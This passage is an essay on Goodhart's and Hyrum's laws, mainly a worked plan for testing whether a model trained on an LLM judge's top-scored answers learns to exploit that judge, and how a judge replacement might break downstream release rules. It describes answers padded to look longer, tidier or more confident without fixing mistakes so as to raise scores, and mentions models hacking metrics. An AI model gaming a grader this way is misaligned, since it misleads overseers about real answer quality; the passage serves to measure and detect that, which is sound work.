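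Some of the stories told about Goodhart's law show a different problem. Thomas and Uminsky illustrate the trouble with metrics using a model meant to find risk factors for stroke in medical records. The model had largely learned to identify people who use a lot of health care, because a stroke is recorded only if the patient sees a doctor and gets a diagnosis. Recorded strokes were a poor proxy for actual strokes from the start, without anyone targeting the measure. The counts of unused library functions are a useful corrective to stories about Hyrum's law.

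Some failures stay hidden, which creates a bias in the other direction. In the 2000s, England's hospitals had a target for waiting times in emergency departments. Official figures showed that 90% of patients waited less than four hours, but in a survey only 69% of patients said they had. Without the survey, the target would have looked like a success. Discounting the stories of failure therefore wouldn't give the right failure rate. To find it, we would need studies that choose their cases before anyone knows the outcome. The retests of ImageNet and Kaggle, and the training runs in which models were slow to hack, are closer to such studies than a collection of famous failures is.

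### Two forecasts for an automated judge

Suppose a company is training a model to answer customers' questions in ways that experts would accept. An automated judge, which is a language model that grades other models' answers, scores each answer from 0 to 10, and the company trains the model on the highest-scoring answers. The company also reports quality as the share of new answers that the same judge scores at least 8. It now plans to replace the judge with a newer one.

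The team should test Goodhart's law while it still has the old judge, starting with the law's conditions. Experts grade 1,000 answers that the judge has also scored, to measure the gap between their grades and its scores. Somebody then rewrites 200 answers that both the experts and the judge rejected, making them longer, tidier or more confident without correcting any mistakes. If many of these now score at least 8, there is an easy way to raise the score without improving the answer.

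Next, the team varies the pressure by training three copies of the model on answers to the same questions. One copy learns from a random answer to each question, another from the highest-scoring of 10 answers, and the third from the highest-scoring of 100. The judge and the experts then grade 1,000 new answers from each copy, and the experts don't know which copy wrote which answer. The team uses new answers because the highest-scoring of 100 old ones will be overrated just by luck. That luck doesn't carry over to new answers, but habits the model learned in training can, such as writing long answers because the judge scores them higher.

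A reasonable forecast from Goodhart's law is that the judge's pass rate will rise at least five percentage points more than the experts' pass rate between the random copy and the best-of-100 copy. For example, if the judge's rate goes from 60% to 80% and the experts' from 60% to 70%, the excess is ten points. The Goodhart effect is weak if the experts' rate levels off after the best-of-10 copy, and strong if it falls.

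If the judge and the experts disagree on about a fifth of the answers, the excess has a margin of error of about four points. An excess below one point would therefore count against the law, if the team had already found a gap and an easy way to exploit it. An excess of three points would be inconclusive. If there was no easy way to exploit the gap, finding no excess would count only against the popular version of the law, which has no conditions. The margin doesn't include chance differences between training runs, so the team should train each copy several times. The test also fails if the same tricks impress both the experts and the judge.

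To apply Hyrum's law, the team needs to list everything that uses the scores, such as reports, alerts and the rule for releasing a new model, and write down what the judge's provider has promised. Suppose the only promise is that better answers get higher scores. A new judge might keep that promise but give higher scores overall, so that 85% of answers score at least 8, compared with 60% under the old judge. If the company releases any model with more than 75% of its answers scoring at least 8, it would now release one that it would have rejected under the old judge. Choosing the highest-scoring of 100 answers would still work, because it depends only on their order.

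The team can rehearse the replacement by changing one detail at a time that it never promised to keep. It could move all the scores up the scale without changing their order, write 8.0 instead of 8, put the explanation before the score, break ties, or slow the judge down. For each change, it should record which uses of the scores break and which lead to a different decision, because a rule that releases the wrong model doesn't produce an error message.

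The law predicts that at least one of these five changes will affect at least one user. If each of the 12 users has a 5% chance of relying on each changed detail, the probability of this is 95%, assuming independence. If the chance is 1%, the probability falls to 45%. So if the team had estimated 5% beforehand and nothing broke, the result would count against the law at this scale, but it would not refute Wright's version, which doesn't specify how many users are needed.

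The best-of-100 copy may score lower after the replacement, and the experts' grades help explain why. In each of these examples, the old judge passed 60% of the random copy's answers and 80% of the best-of-100 copy's.

| Experts' pass rates (random copy, best-of-100 copy) | New judge's pass rates | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 64% | 60%, 65% | The old judge's score was inflated, as Goodhart's law predicts. |
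| 60%, 80% | 60%, 65% | The model learned a style that the new judge handles badly, which is a dependence of the kind Hyrum's law describes. |
| 60%, 80% | 45%, 65% | The new judge is stricter with both copies. |

If the new judge is the only one that disagrees with the experts, it may also have detected mistakes that they missed, so somebody should read a sample of the disputed answers.

Grading 3,000 answers at two minutes each would take experts about 100 hours. The team can reuse those grades to check the new judge by having it score the saved answers. But if the new judge then selects the training data, the team will soon need fresh grades, because the model will start to learn what the new judge scores highly too.
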